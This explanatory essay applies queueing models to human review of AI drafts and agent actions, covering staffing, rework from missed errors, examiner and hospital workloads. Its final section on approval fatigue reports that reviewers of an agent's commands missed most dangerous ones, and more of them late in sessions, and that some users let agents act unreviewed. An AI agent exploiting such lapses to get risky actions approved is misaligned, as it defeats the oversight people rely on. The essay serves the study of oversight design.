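Real operations can come close to these figures. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum describe best-practice call centres with many hundreds of staff who are busy 90–95% of the time, while about half of callers get an answer immediately. They add that most call centres, even well-run ones, don't consistently achieve this. For a review team of five, 95% is a poor target because items would wait about 18 minutes on average.

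### The cost of each decision

Delay is only one of the costs of a gate. The insurer also pays the clerks, and it loses money on errors that get through. For each quote the agent handles:

cost = c × pay/λ + f × d × (W + s) + e × L × (1 − f × q)

The first term spreads the clerks' hourly pay over all quotes. In the second term, d is the cost of delaying one quote by an hour, and it applies to the added latency of reviewed quotes. In the last term, e is the share of proposals with a serious error, L is the loss from each such error that takes effect, and q is the share of errors that a review catches.

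Suppose a clerk costs $60 an hour and each hour of delay costs $20 because the car occupies a repair bay. At a 96% share, a sixth clerk adds $1.00 to the cost of each quote ($60 divided by 60 quotes). The average wait for the 96% of quotes that are reviewed falls from 22.5 minutes to 2.2, which saves about $6.50 per quote. At an 80% share, the same clerk would save only about 55 cents per quote and wouldn't be worth hiring.

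Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2000), in *Dimensioning large call centers*, turn this comparison into a version of the square-root rule in which β depends only on the ratio of delay cost to pay. For the insurer the ratio is one third, which gives a β of about 0.54. With a load of 4.8, the rule gives 4.8 + 0.54 × √4.8, or almost exactly six clerks, and a check with the Erlang C formula shows that five or seven would cost more. They report in the journal version that the rule was exactly right or off by one person over a wide range of cases, including very small systems.

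These savings are long-run averages. At a 96% share, the queue takes about a week of working time to settle, so if the five clerks start each day with an empty list, adding a sixth will save less than $6.50 per quote.

### The best review share

The best review share also depends on the cost of errors. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals contain a serious error, each error costs $400 if it takes effect, and a review catches 80% of them. Without a gate, errors would cost an average of $20 per quote, and each review would prevent an average of $16 in losses. The $16 average assumes the insurer picks quotes for review at random. If it sent the most doubtful quotes first, the early reviews would prevent more losses and the later ones fewer.

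| Review share | Clerks | Pay | Delay | Missed errors | Total per quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | $0 | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 80% | 5 | $5.00 | $2.07 | $7.20 | $14.27 |
| 85% | 5 | $5.00 | $2.65 | $6.40 | $14.05 |
| 90% | 5 | $5.00 | $3.79 | $5.60 | $14.39 |
| 96% | 5 | $5.00 | $8.81 | $4.64 | $18.45 |
| 96% | 6 | $6.00 | $2.29 | $4.64 | $12.93 |

With five clerks, reviewing about 85% of quotes is cheapest. Each additional review prevents $16 of losses at any share, but the delay it causes, mostly to other quotes, costs about $9 at an 80% share, $15 at 85%, $34 at 90% and $209 at 96%. The model in *Queue & AI* puts a similar price on reviewers' time, which limits how long a person should spend on each draft.

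The best share for five clerks falls as delay becomes more expensive and rises with the cost of an error:

| Cost of an hour's delay | Each missed error costs $200 | $400 | $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| $20 | 79% | 85% | 90% |
| $40 | 69% | 79% | 85% |

Doubling both costs leaves the best share unchanged, because the clerks' pay is the same whatever share they review. For the same reason, the table doesn't show whether the team is worth having. With $20 delays and $200 errors, the five clerks' lowest possible total is $10.67 per quote, while having no gate would cost $10.

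The best share to review also depends on the size of the team. With $20 delays and $400 errors, adding a sixth clerk makes it worthwhile to review every quote, at a total cost of $12.65. A manager who kept the team at five and adjusted only the share would choose 85% and miss this cheaper option.

Long review queues also make careless reviewing look profitable. When five clerks review 96% of quotes, checking less and spending half a minute less on each review cuts the cost of delay by $5.92 per quote. The insurer saves money overall even if the clerks catch only half of the errors instead of 80%. With six clerks, the same change cuts the cost of delay by only 53 cents per quote, and the insurer loses money if the catch rate falls below about 77%.

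### Queues in models of AI referral

Recent papers on AI referral include some of these costs but usually don't connect them all. In July 2026, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* tested classifiers on 15 public datasets, including credit card fraud and component failures in heavy trucks' air pressure systems. Under its method, *conformal abstention*, experts decide the cases that the classifier can't narrow to one answer. One version of the method referred 38.3% of cases on average, and a more cautious version referred 71.9%. At the insurer's volume, these shares would keep 1.9 and 3.6 clerks busy.

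The paper derives a break-even price for expert review, which is the reduction in error costs divided by the share of cases referred. When the cost of missing a positive case, such as a fraud, rose from 5 to 50 times that of a false alarm, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 in the same units. Expert review still produced savings as long as the experts were wrong less than 18% of the time.

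The paper models the experts as a team with a shared queue, as in the Erlang C model, and adds a delay term equal to the probability that a case waits multiplied by the expected cost of the wait. This term is correct if the probability counts cases that skip review as not waiting and the expected cost is an average over only the cases that wait. But the experiments use a fixed cost per review, so they don't show how congestion would change the results.

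A break-even price can also hide congestion, because it is an average over all referred cases. At the insurer's 96% share with five clerks, the average cost of a review is $14.39 in pay and delay. That is below the break-even price of $16, so the gate appears worthwhile, even though one more review adds $209 of delay.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases finish automatically on the same day, and the rest go to people. The paper's latency model has a fast group of cases, which take only the automated processing time, and a slow group, which take that time plus a fixed period for human review. If p is the share of fast cases, the average is:

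average time = automated time + (1 − p) × review period

The model is symbolic, and the paper gives no measured times for it. Guda and colleagues conclude that referring fewer cases reduces the number that wait for review but not how long each one waits. This follows from the model's fixed review period, which is a reasonable assumption if reviewers have plenty of spare capacity or always answer just before an agreed deadline.

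At a busy gate, referring fewer cases also shortens the wait for those still referred. When the insurer's five clerks review 90% of quotes, review adds 12.6 minutes per reviewed quote, or 11.4 minutes averaged over all quotes. Cutting the share to 80% would lower that average to 10.1 minutes if the delay per reviewed quote stayed the same. The queueing formula gives 6.2 minutes, because the time spent waiting in the queue falls from 7.6 minutes to 2.8.

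Guda and colleagues also argue that limits on calls to outside services, rather than the number of reviewers, determine how many cases the system can handle. In their deployment, the review queue grew in proportion to the cases referred. Reviewers can manage that growth while they have time to spare, but if one case in five needs human review, volume can grow only until those cases fill the reviewers' hours.

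### Audit rates and staffing in a simulation

In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary both the share of outputs reviewed and the number of reviewers. The reviewers help a company choose between versions of a service, such as several customer-support bots. A language model scores every output cheaply but may be biased, so people audit some outputs to correct the scores. Outputs don't wait for approval, but the delay matters because the company can't choose a version until enough audits have come back.

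The experiment simulates four versions with true success rates of 70%, 65%, 55% and 50%. The versions take turns producing outputs at a combined rate of either 0.6 or 1.1 per unit of time. Each output goes to an audit with a fixed probability of 40%, 70% or 100%, and one or two auditors work through a shared list in order of arrival. Auditing a success takes one unit of time and auditing a failure takes five, for an average of 2.6. Utilisation is therefore (2.6 × output rate × audit share) / number of auditors.

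A run succeeds when the audits show, with 95% confidence, that one version is within five percentage points of the best. It fails if this hasn't happened after 20,000 outputs. The procedure uses each version's results in the order of its outputs, so one late audit holds up all the later results for that version. Ao and colleagues ran every combination 200 times:

| Outputs per unit of time | Auditors | Audit share | Utilisation | Successful runs | Average audits pending at the end |
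|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 62% | 183 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 70% | 109% | 199 | 832 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 156% | 133 | 6,593 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 40% | 31% | 183 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 70% | 55% | 200 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 100% | 78% | 200 | 2.2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 40% | 114% | 165 | 821 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 70% | 200% | 16 | 6,976 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 100% | 286% | 0 | 13,005 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 40% | 57% | 183 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 70% | 100% | 200 | 77 |
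| 1.1 | 2 | 100% | 143% | 169 | 5,177 |

When the auditors can keep up, auditing 70% of outputs instead of 40% raises the number of successful runs from 183 to 200, because the estimates become more precise. When they can't keep up, a higher audit share can produce less usable evidence. With one auditor and 1.1 outputs per unit of time, an audit share of 40% succeeded in 165 runs and a share of 100% in none. The 100% share failed because a run of 20,000 outputs lasts about 18,200 units of time, in which one auditor can finish about 7,000 audits. The remaining 13,000 would take almost twice as long as the run to clear.

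A project that ends can still succeed with utilisation above 100%. At 109%, 199 of 200 runs succeeded because enough audits came back before the backlog grew too large. A permanent gate at that utilisation would fall further behind every week.

Even with enough auditors, reviewing everything can be wasteful. With two auditors and 0.6 outputs per unit of time, auditing 70% of outputs succeeded in every run, as did auditing all of them, but cost 24% less. Ao and colleagues recommend that managers choose staffing and the rate of submissions together. Their cost figures include 1 unit per output and 10 per audit, but omit auditors' idle time and late decisions. Adding a second auditor therefore appears free, and it cuts the average cost of a run from 201,976 to 133,946 at 0.6 outputs per unit of time and a 100% audit share. A company that pays its auditors by the hour would have to weigh that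 saving against the second auditor's wages.

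## When missed errors come back as work: a 2026 model of AI drafts under review

The insurer's cost formula charged $400 for every serious error the clerks missed, but it left out the time such errors can take up later. A customer who receives a wrong letter complains, and somebody on the same team has to find the mistake and write again, which leaves the team less time to review new drafts.

In *Queue & AI*, published in May 2026, Bartolucci and Vivo build a queueing model around the work that missed errors create. A team can do each task by hand, or let an AI system write a draft and then review it. When the review misses an error, the same team spends more time fixing it, which Bartolucci and Vivo call *rework*.

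Suppose one specialist at the insurer answers customers who dispute a settlement. For a drafted reply:

human time = review time + (chance that an error escapes × average rework time)

In the paper's main example, writing a reply by hand takes an hour on average, while reviewing a draft takes half an hour. Reviewers miss an error in 15% of drafts. A drafted reply takes an average of 0.85 hours (51 minutes) of human time, which implies about 140 minutes of rework for each missed error (30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51).

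Drafting therefore saves nine minutes a reply on average, but it makes the time each reply takes much less predictable. By hand, most replies take between 40 and 80 minutes, and the variability is 0.10. With drafts, 85% of replies take 30 minutes and the rest average almost three hours, which raises the variability to 1.25.

### Less work, longer waits

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait for each way of working:

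| Disputes per hour | Wait, replies by hand | Wait, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 min | 20 min |
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.7 | 1.28 hours | 1.40 hours |
| 0.8 | 2.20 hours | 2.03 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |
| 0.95 | 10.5 hours | 4.0 hours |

Drafting lengthens the wait when the specialist has plenty of spare time and shortens it when the specialist is near capacity. The wait is the same with or without drafting at about 0.76 disputes an hour.

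The wait is proportional to the average of the squared task time and inversely proportional to spare capacity. The crossing occurs because drafting raises both. The average of the squared task time is 48% higher with drafts because a few replies take so long. At 0.5 disputes an hour, drafting raises spare capacity from 50% to 57.5%, which is too little to offset the long replies. At 0.9 an hour, it raises spare capacity from 10% to 23.5%, which more than offsets them.

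In general, drafting shortens the wait if:

(1 + variability with drafts)/(1 + variability by hand) < (time by hand/time with drafts)² × (spare capacity with drafts/spare capacity by hand)

To meet this condition, the variability with drafts would have to be below about 0.75 at 0.5 disputes an hour, but could be as high as 2.6 at 0.9 an hour. If drafting instead cut the average human time further, to less than 42 minutes, and variability stayed at 1.25, the wait would be shorter at every arrival rate.

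The disadvantage of drafting is small when human time is added to the wait. At 0.5 disputes an hour, the total is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with drafts. In this example, drafting never increases the total by much more than a minute.

### Rescuing an overloaded queue

At 1.1 disputes an hour, a specialist who writes every reply by hand falls further behind each day. AI drafts can bring utilisation below one, but only if a drafted reply takes less human time than a handwritten one, with the rework included. The specialist also has to use drafts for enough of the disputes. If h is the time by hand and a is the human time with drafts, the minimum share is:

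(λh − 1)/(λ(h − a))

The numerator is the excess work that arrives each hour, and the denominator is the work that drafting would save if the specialist used it for every reply. At 1.1 disputes an hour, the minimum is 0.1/(1.1 × 0.15), or about 61%. At 1.05 an hour, it is 32%. Above 1.18 an hour, even drafting every reply isn't enough.

Just above the 61% minimum share of AI drafts, the queue is stable but waits are extremely long. With AI drafts for 80% of the 1.1 disputes an hour, the average wait is 26 working hours, and with drafts for all of them it is still 14. Bartolucci and Vivo show that if all tasks are alike, the shortest wait always comes from either the highest or the lowest share that keeps the queue stable. (If the lowest share is the 61% minimum, the specialist has to stay slightly above it.) They acknowledge that this changes when some tasks suit AI better than others. A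 specialist who kept the unusual disputes and left the routine ones to the AI system could have a shorter wait than at either extreme.

The specialist's limit is 1.18 disputes an hour. A manager who timed only the reviews, at 30 minutes a draft, would put it at two. If a complaints department corrects the missed errors instead, the specialist's queue may well be stable at a higher rate, but the corrections then take up that department's time.

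AI drafting can also fail to save human time. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and doctors, in which AI-drafted replies often created more editing work than they saved. The drafts tended to be too long and to include irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which covers 75 health professionals in New York, staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never received one, and an unneeded draft adds reading time without replacing any writing.

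### How long to check a draft

The specialist could spend less than half an hour on each review, at the price of more rework. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that checking finds the easiest errors first, so that each further minute finds fewer:

chance that an error escapes = p × exp(−κs)

Here p is the chance that the draft contains an error, s is the review time and κ is the rate at which review finds errors. With κ = 2 per hour, the value in the paper's later examples, every 21 minutes of review halves the remaining risk. A fuller version of the formula also includes errors that review cannot find.

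If 15% of drafts still contain an error after half an hour at this speed, about 41% must have contained one at the start. The table shows what other review times would then do:

| Review time | Drafts sent with an error | Human time per reply | Wait at 0.5 disputes an hour | Wait at 0.9 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 25% | 50 min | 52 min | 3.6 hours |
| 30 min | 15% | 51 min | 42 min | 3.1 hours |
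| 45 min | 9% | 58 min | 43 min | 5.0 hours |
| 60 min | 6% | 68 min | 56 min | no steady state |

Cutting the review to 15 minutes saves only about a minute of human time and makes the wait longer, because more replies lead to long corrections. At 0.9 disputes an hour, doubling the review to an hour would overload the specialist.

### Which drafts to check

Few reviewers give every draft the same time. A vague citation or a missing calculation suggests a risky draft, and a routine request suggests a safe one. In the second part of the model, the reviewer estimates the chance of an error, p, from such signs and then chooses the review time that makes this cost as low as possible:

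θ × s + K × p × exp(−κs)

K is the loss from an escaped error. θ is the price of an hour of review, which comes from the delay that the hour imposes on everyone else in the queue. The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKp an hour, so checking is worthwhile only if κKp exceeds θ. This gives a risk threshold:

p* = θ/(κK)

The reviewer passes drafts below the threshold unchecked. The reviewer checks each draft above it until the remaining risk falls to p*, which takes (1/κ) × ln(p/p*) hours. Every checked draft therefore leaves review with the same remaining risk, however risky it was at the start.

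*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) has the same kind of rule without a queue. It uses the same law of detection, taken from Koopman's work on search in the 1940s. In its example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it and ten hours to deal with it if it escapes. Drafts are worth checking if more than about 0.85% of them contain an error. Above that rate, a better AI system makes reviews shorter but doesn't reduce the share of errors that escape, because the reviewer uses the improvement to stop sooner.

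The queue matters because θ rises as the reviewer nears capacity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) studies a similar trade-off in diagnostic services, where one more test makes a diagnosis more accurate but keeps others waiting.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same 0.75 drafts an hour. In the second, risky drafts are more common. The table combines the results they report with others that follow from their formulas, taking the model's unit of time as an hour:

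| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of an error before review | 40% | 69% |
| Threshold for checking | 11% | 33% |
| Average review time | 32 min | 21 min |
| Drafts sent with an error | 9% | 32% |
| Utilisation | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait | 45 min | 1 hour 46 min |

When the drafts get worse, the reviewer spends a third less time on each one, and more than three times as many errors escape. This happens because the reviewer is weighing the risk in one draft against the delay to all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that it doesn't require tiredness or carelessness.

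The paper's calculation probably overstates how much checking a busy reviewer should give up. It gives review time more weight as the queue grows but keeps the loss from an escaped error, K, the same in both workloads. If the same team does the rework, an hour of rework delays the queue just as an hour of review does, so K should rise too. In this example, an escaped error takes 1.5 hours to correct, so one more minute spent on a draft with a 30% chance of an error would save 0.3 × 2 × 1.5, or 0.9 minutes of rework. The extra minute would add almost nothing to the total work, and it would make the long corrections rarer.

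With the riskier mix and the same parameters, lowering the threshold from 33% to 20% would reduce the share of drafts sent with an error from 32% to 20% and shorten the average wait from 1.76 hours to about 1.70. A reviewer who followed the published rule would therefore check too little, even if short waits were the only goal.

When an hour of rework costs as much as an hour of review, congestion still raises the risk threshold for checking a draft, but in this example never above one third. Above that level of risk, a minute of review saves more than a minute of rework, so a reviewer should check the draft however long the queue is.

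### Do reviewers follow such a rule?

The rule is hard for a reviewer to follow because it requires judging both the risk in the draft and the delay to others. Kremer and de Véricourt (2023), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested similar rules on people in a laboratory. When the queue was long, the best policy was sometimes to make a diagnosis with little or no information. Participants showed systematic biases in applying these rules.

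Lijo tested an AI reviewer that checked short company briefs against official filings. The reviewer checked more when he told it that the drafts contained more errors, but it switched abruptly from checking almost nothing to checking everything. This switch fits the idea of a threshold better than it fits a gradual increase in review time above the threshold. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs, so people may respond differently.

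The logarithm in the review-time formula also depends on the assumed law of detection. Lijo shows that the best review time no longer follows a logarithm if errors become easier or harder to find as a review goes on. He also shows that, under any law of detection, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks more than a well-informed one and never lets fewer errors through.

### Rework as a separate job

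The model adds rework to the original task, as if the specialist corrected a mistake immediately after the review. In practice, someone may not notice an error until days later, and the correction then joins the queue as a new job. Takács studied queues with returning jobs in 1963, and *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue* (2021) describes how a returning customer may have to wait for others who arrived later.

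The main example changes considerably if corrections come back at random times, long after the original reply. The specialist then has many half-hour reviews and a few separate corrections of 140 minutes, instead of some jobs that last almost three hours. At 0.5 disputes an hour, the average wait with drafts falls from 42 minutes to 33, the same as by hand. Drafting becomes the faster method at about 0.52 disputes an hour instead of 0.76. But replies with an error wait twice, once for the review and once for the correction. Counting both waits raises that threshold to about 0.69.

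The amount of rework still matters in such a queue. *Heavy traffic analysis of roving server networks* (2016) models a factory in which some products need rework, and concludes that controlling the chance of rework is crucial to keeping waits acceptable.

### More reviewers and irregular arrivals

The model also treats a team as one fast worker, so a long correction blocks the whole queue, whereas in a real team the others can continue. A common approximation for teams multiplies the wait from the Erlang C formula by the variability factor in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. For five specialists who receive 2.5 disputes an hour, it gives an average wait of 1.7 minutes when they work by hand and 1.5 minutes when they use AI drafts. With five people and these task times, drafting gives the shorter wait at every arrival rate.

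Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts of arrivals to increase the disadvantage of drafting. Kingman's approximation, which they recommend for bursty work, suggests the opposite in their main example. If the gaps between disputes had a variability of 2.25, the wait at 0.5 disputes an hour would be about 71 minutes by hand and 66 with drafts. Drafting saves time, which helps the specialist catch up after a burst. The approximation is rough at such a quiet gate, so the exact difference is unreliable.

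The finding that drafting slows down a quiet queue therefore applies mainly to a single reviewer who corrects errors straight away. But the condition for stabilizing an overloaded queue depends only on average times and the team's capacity, so it also holds for any number of reviewers, bursty arrivals and rework that comes back later.

Even that condition assumes fixed capacity. This is reasonable for paid staff, but scientific journals rely on volunteers. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models reviewers who give less time when they expect each hour of review to establish less new knowledge. As AI makes papers easier to write, weak work becomes harder to tell from strong work at first glance, and more of the reviewers' time goes to weak papers. Past a certain point, the time reviewers offer stops growing and may shrink.

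### Evidence on missed errors and rework

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to a workplace. Outside evidence covers parts of the model, such as the chance that a review misses an error. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal with the errors adequately. These physicians did considerably worse than the model's specialist, who misses 37% of errors in a half-hour review in the example above. The study was small, and it did not measure how much work the errors would cause.

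The best field data on the extra work come from software. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, launched in preview in June 2021. They compared projects in programming languages Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Less active contributors submitted more code, and each submission needed 2.4% more revisions. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer code changes of their own.

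These revisions took place before the code entered the project, so they lengthened the review and did not come from errors it had missed. In the model's terms, the study shows a higher arrival rate and a slightly longer review time. The coding assistant in the study is also now five years old.

Evidence on later repairs is mixed. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites one study that linked AI use to more rework and review, and another, by Borg and colleagues, that found no significant difference in later maintenance. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described the whole loop, in which a heavier load leads to tiredness, then to shallow or missed reviews, and later to repair work. Their accounts support the mechanism but don't show how many hours of work it adds.

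A company could measure those hours by linking each correction to the task that caused it. Bartolucci and Vivo expect the variability to be the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on rare, long corrections. In their main example, 100 drafted tasks would lead to only about 15 corrections, and some might not appear until long after the company had finished counting.

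## Patent examiners and hospital staff: what happens when reviewers speed up

The formulas so far mostly hold the average review time fixed, but people often work faster when a queue builds up in front of them. If 16 claims an hour reach the refund clerk, who normally spends five minutes on each, the backlog grows by four an hour. To keep up, the clerk must average less than 3.75 minutes per claim (60 minutes divided by 16).

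If the clerk cuts the average review to three minutes, capacity rises to 20 claims an hour, utilisation is 80%, and the average wait is 12 minutes. The wait was 25 minutes at 10 claims an hour with full-length reviews, so a manager who watches only the queue would think the gate had improved.

Shorter reviews probably miss more, however. If a five-minute review catches 80% of errors, the law of detection in Bartolucci and Vivo's model implies that a three-minute review catches about 62%. With errors in 5% of claims, the two situations compare as follows:

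| | 10 claims an hour, 5 min each | 16 claims an hour, 3 min each |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 25 min | 12 min |
| Errors caught per day | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Errors missed per day | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Missed errors triple, but the clerk also catches more errors than before because more arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions can respond only to the errors they observe, so a manager who counted caught errors would see a second sign of improvement.

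### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence on what reviewers do with less time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. An examiner has to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it, so refusing usually takes more work than approving. Obviousness is one of the most laborious reasons to establish, because the examiner has to find several earlier inventions and explain why a skilled person would have thought of combining them.

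The office also cuts an examiner's allotted hours per application by roughly 10–15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications that the office decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so lasting differences in leniency between examiners don't affect the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group, so promoted examiners shouldn't be getting easier ones.

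| Pay grade | Hours per application, simple tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate since GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 |

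Across all grades, examiners granted 68% of applications. The total rise in the grant rate is 19 percentage points, but it shrinks to about 11 when Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of promotion from that of years on the job. Their other checks give 9 to 14 points. They estimate that the office would issue 60,000–80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as one at GS-7.

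Examiners also searched less. On average, examiners rather than applicants supplied 54.5% of the earlier documents cited in a patent, and this share was four points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Obviousness accounted for an average of 45% of rejections, and its share fell by 4.4 points. These changes are modest given that the hours were halved, but they are in the direction we would expect from a shortage of time.

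The evidence that the extra patents were invalid is weaker than the findings on searches and grants. Frakes and Wasserman had no legal verdict on each patent, so they looked at whether owners thought it worth paying to renew. Owners were about 21 points less likely to renew a patent from a GS-14 examiner after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. The extra grants can't explain all of the eight-year drop. The same examiners would have refused at most 28% of the GS-14 patents at GS-7 (19 points out of a grant rate of at least 68), so even if owners had abandoned all of these, renewals would have fallen by no more than 28 points.

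Less supervision could also explain the higher grant rate, because examiners gain the right to sign decisions alone, but they gain it only in the last two promotions, and the rate rose in earlier ones too. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally have checked less as examiners were promoted. They think reduced time is the more likely cause because obviousness rejections, which take longest, fell most consistently, while rejections on some quicker grounds did not fall.

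### Hospital staff under load

The cuts at the patent office followed a schedule regardless of the backlog, but hospital staff can choose to speed up when they see work accumulating. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured this in two jobs at a large US teaching hospital: moving patients between departments and caring for them around heart and chest surgery.

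The transport data cover about 17,000 trips, which took 13 minutes on average. When the share of busy transporters rose by 20%, trips became about 3% faster. Transporters have little room to cut corners, because the patient has to reach the right place however busy the shift is, so this small speedup should mostly reflect extra effort.

Staff in the surgical unit responded far more strongly. Across 2,740 patients, a 10% rise in occupied beds shortened the stay by about 20%, or more than two days. Staff could also make room by sending patients home sooner. A reviewer at a gate can similarly approve work early, since nothing physical prevents it.

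Kc and Terwiesch also measured *overwork*, which they defined as above-usual load over the preceding four hours for transporters and the preceding week for the surgical unit. Overworked staff slowed down. After a week with the surgical unit's load one percentage point above average, patients stayed about 2% longer, or six hours. After four hours at a 20% higher load, transporters would lose roughly half of the speed they had gained.

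About 6.8% of the surgical patients died in hospital. For patients admitted after a week with load ten points above normal, the estimated risk was 2.2 percentage points higher, at about 9%. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 7% to 12%. Crowding in the unit had no significant direct effect on deaths in hospital unless it had lasted.

Early discharge did less harm. For each day a patient left early, the odds of dying in the following month rose by 14%, but such deaths were rare, so the increase affected fewer than one patient in 1,000.

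Studies of other hospitals show that load can slow work as well as speed it up. Batt and Terwiesch (2012), in *Doctors Under Load*, found that crowding in an emergency department delayed common steps such as collecting laboratory samples, while doctors and nurses changed their clinical practice to save time. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that stays in 203 California hospitals grew longer as beds filled, until a tipping point beyond which hospitals discharged patients early. The manager of a review gate therefore can't assume that reviewers will speed up steadily as the queue grows.

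### A queue that changes the reviewer's speed

Speeding up can be sensible. Kc and Terwiesch describe earlier theory in which a worker weighs the harm of waiting against the drawbacks of working fast. In that theory, the best speed never falls as the queue grows, because each minute saved shortens the wait for everyone in line.

To see how this limits the wait, suppose the clerk spends five minutes on a claim when there are up to three at the gate, and speeds up to three minutes when there are four or more. With random arrivals and exponential review times, the results are:

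| Claims per hour | Wait at a steady 5 min | Wait if the clerk speeds up | Claims finished at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 min | 7 min | 31% |
| 14 | grows without limit | 12 min | 60% |
| 18 | grows without limit | 32 min | 88% |

At 14 claims an hour, the clerk who speeds up keeps the queue stable but finishes most claims at the faster pace. As the rate rises from 10 to 14 claims an hour, the wait grows by only five minutes while the share of hurried claims almost doubles, so that share is a better warning of overload than the wait.

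Fatigue makes a reviewer's speed depend on past workload as well as the current queue. In the surgical unit, a week at 10% above the usual load is estimated to lengthen the stays that follow by almost a fifth. While the unit was still busy, staff would also speed up in response to the load, which would roughly offset the effect of fatigue, but the slowdown would remain after the load returned to normal.

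If the refund clerk slowed down by the same proportion after a hectic week, the average review would take six minutes and capacity would fall from 12 claims an hour to 10. With the usual 10 claims arriving each hour, the clerk would have no time to clear that week's backlog. The backlog would keep the clerk under pressure and prolong the fatigue, and any further slowdown would make the queue grow even at the normal arrival rate. The shop would have to send help or hold back claims until the clerk recovered.

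This spiral is possible, but Kc and Terwiesch did not observe it. The length of a surgical patient's hospital stay is also only a rough guide to how fast a clerk works.

### Approval fatigue

Tired hospital staff slowed down, which at least made the problem visible as a longer queue. Reviewers of AI agents may instead speed up when tired, because approving takes one click. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people confirm so many requests that they stop examining them closely.

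The most direct measurement comes from a test in which people reviewed an agent's commands, some of them dangerous. According to a summary on the developer site Hyrax, the reviewers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

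The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but differences between long and short sessions could explain part of it. Even at the start, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole problem. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it was replacing manual review with the classifier as the default.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which are longer descriptions of what it intends to do. The same people evidently can say no when they have something to judge, although they may reject many plans over taste rather than safety.

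Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Because the study started from reports, its counts don't show what share of all users bypass review, but they indicate that unclear prompts and too many prompts are separate problems.

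Much recent writing on approval fatigue does not measure it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. This shows that developers are concerned about the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

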